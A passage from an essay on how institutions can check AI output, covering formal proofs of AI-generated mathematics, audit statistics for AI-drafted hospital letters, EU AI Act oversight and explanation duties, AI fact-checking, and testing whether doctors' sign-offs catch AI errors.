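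A formal proof also covers only what is in the file. OpenAI's paper adds a result about multiplying polynomials that the Lean file leaves out, so readers must rely on the paper's ordinary argument for that result. This limit mattered more in OpenAI's October 6 release, which dealt with 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

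The Fourier theorem also doesn't justify expecting faster MRI scanners, which all use the FFT. Maier estimates that the saving on a million samples could be at most four- or fivefold, the ratio of log *N* (roughly 20) to √(log *N*) (roughly 4.5). Maier adds that the model excludes the time spent moving data and reading memory, which is most of the running time on a real machine.

### Proof without understanding

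In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. The signatories accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they object to AI companies treating such problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. The solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign that someone had new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying the solution, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook.

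A proof used to be evidence both that a theorem was true and that somebody understood why. A Lean proof supports the theorem's truth better than any human referee could, but it is hardly evidence that anyone understands why the theorem is true. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, remarks that most of the OpenAI employees who released the October papers don't understand what is in them.

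Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who work on problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding to solve problems. He worries that the declaration makes the second temperament look like a mistake.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), which is that what counts as understanding, or even as a proof, has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. That is true, but each part of that proof had a human author who could answer questions about it, while a machine's proof may have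 only the machine to answer them.

Asking the AI for an explanation may work rather well, though. Harvey used long discussions with Claude to understand the new multiplication algorithm, so AI could supply the understanding as well as the proof if mathematicians have a reason to seek it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations", much as mathematicians have had credit for proving open problems. Universities and journals decide what earns credit, so they could make this change. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* commits the company to better exposition and citations in future releases, but an AI company has less reason than a mathematics department to care whether students can follow a proof.

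### What 300 clean checks establish

Most institutions that use AI have neither a proof nor a trial of 106,000 people, but they can audit its output. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft 20,000 discharge letters a year for adults on its general wards. Doctors there compare 300 randomly chosen letters with the patients' records and find no errors.

If each letter independently has a probability *p* of being wrong, the chance of 300 clean letters is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. At an error rate of 1%, that is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean audit less than 5% of the time, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean checks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

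An error rate below 1% could still mean almost 200 wrong letters a year. To bring the upper limit on the error rate down to 0.1%, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 letters and find no errors. A single error among the 300 letters would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The doctors may also miss some errors. If they notice only 80% of the errors in the letters they check, finding none in 300 letters puts the limit at about 1.2%.

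The result applies only to the kind of letter that the hospital sampled. Suppose the hospital had sampled from all its wards and only six of the 300 letters had been about children. Even if all six were free of errors, that would be compatible with an error rate of up to 39% in letters about children, so the audit would show very little about them, however low the overall error rate was. The hospital would also need a new sample if the developer changed the model, even a week later.

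The sample has to be random, too, and letters that merely drew no complaints don't count as clean checks.

### Oversight and explanation in EU law

The European Union's AI Act requires some checks on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and AI in regulated products such as many medical devices.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much. For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some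 exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The requirement for two people resembles a real check, at least if the second person doesn't see the first one's answer. The clause about awareness is much weaker. In Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health claims, a warning icon on its own didn't reduce people's trust, and a paragraph about automation bias in a user manual may not reduce it either.

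Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant could learn that the lender rejected them because of a credit score that used an old address.

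Article 86 doesn't require an account of the computation inside the model, which is probably wise given how unreliable such accounts are. But it also gives the applicant no right to know the system's error rate for people like her, and without that she can't judge whether the score was a good reason to turn her down. The article generally doesn't cover medical devices either, so it wouldn't help a woman who wanted to know why an AI had classified her mammogram as low-risk.

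Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them, effective July 27. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act from the oversight duties, but it applies only if a system counts as high-risk, so people will probably make little use of it before December 2027.

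### One certifier or many intermediaries

Laws like this assume that some central body can tell which systems deserve trust. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* doubts this for AI systems that detect and suppress misinformation. Its argument is roughly:

1. To know that a claim the AI has flagged is misinformation, developers need to know that the AI selects claims reliably.
2. To know that it selects claims reliably, they need to know that the claims it flags are misinformation.
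3. They have no independent access to either fact.
4. So they can't easily know whether the system works, and giving it power over what people read invites unchecked confidence in it.

The third step is false for many uses of AI. In the Swedish trial, later diagnoses revealed cancers that screening had missed. A legal database shows whether a case exists, and a kernel checks whether a proof is valid. In these fields a central body can measure reliability without circular reasoning, and it would be wasteful for every hospital or court to do it separately.

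The argument is much stronger for disputed political claims, which are the paper's real subject. Its example is the phrase "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency reports about one death after every 100,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, though the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths. Anyone can check that figure, but whether the phrase is misleading depends on how safe people expect a vaccine to be, and no test set contains the answer. Developers might appeal to expert consensus, but according to the paper, experts sometimes agree for practical reasons, consensus changes, and the facts least likely to change, such as that the Sun is a star, are seldom in dispute.

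The paper favours relying on human intermediaries, such as journalists, podcasters and campaign groups, who carry information from experts to the public and criticise one another openly. AI would be one more fallible source among them. A journalist who knows why a rumour appeals to a particular group can explain to that group what is wrong with it. Deleting the rumour leaves the group without that explanation and makes it harder for anyone to find out why people believed it.

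The paper concedes what it calls the symmetry problem, that bad intermediaries can win trust by the same methods as good ones. It answers that there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and that pretending to have one is worse. This is honest, but someone who has to decide about a vaccine this week must still choose between intermediaries who tell different stories, and she would do better to start with one who can cite a clinical trial.

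Competition also requires competitors that don't all rely on the same source. If a newspaper, a podcast and a patients' group each draft their material with the same chatbot, they may all repeat the same mistake in different words. Marchal and colleagues recommend technical records of where information came from and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. Certifiers could publish their test questions and results, at least after each round of testing, so that rivals can check the certificate for mistakes, as Ikesan could check OpenAI's proof.

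### Signing without looking

A hospital could meet most of these demands on paper by having a doctor sign every report an AI system writes. A critic will say that this only moves the blame, since the vendor can point to the doctor and the hospital can point to the signature. A doctor who has to sign 200 reports in an hour has 18 seconds for each. In the Avianca case, LoDuca signed a filing without checking the cases it cited, some of which ChatGPT had made up.

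The critic is right about many such arrangements, and the hospital can't tell from its ordinary records whether its own is one of them. Suppose the doctor corrects ten reports out of 10,000. The AI may have made ten errors, all of which the doctor caught, or 100, of which the doctor missed 90.

The hospital can find out by slipping 50 reports with known mistakes into the doctor's queue and removing them before they can reach a patient. If the doctor catches 30 of the 50, the AI probably made about 17 errors, of which the doctor corrected ten. If the doctor catches only five, the AI probably made roughly 100. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. The planted mistakes have to resemble the AI's own, or the test will overstate the share of the AI's errors that the doctor catches.

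A poor score may not be the doctor's fault. Nobody can compare a report with a scan in 18 seconds. The Polish colonoscopy study also suggests that doctors can lose some skill by relying on AI, and those who do will miss errors however hard they look. Whoever set the pace should share the blame. The High Court told the heads of law firms something similar.

If more time and training don't improve the score, the hospital should consider dropping the signature and using the doctor's hours for random audits or the riskiest reports. The Swedish trial did something like this when it used the AI to assign some scans to one radiologist instead of two, and the procedure as a whole still found more cancers.
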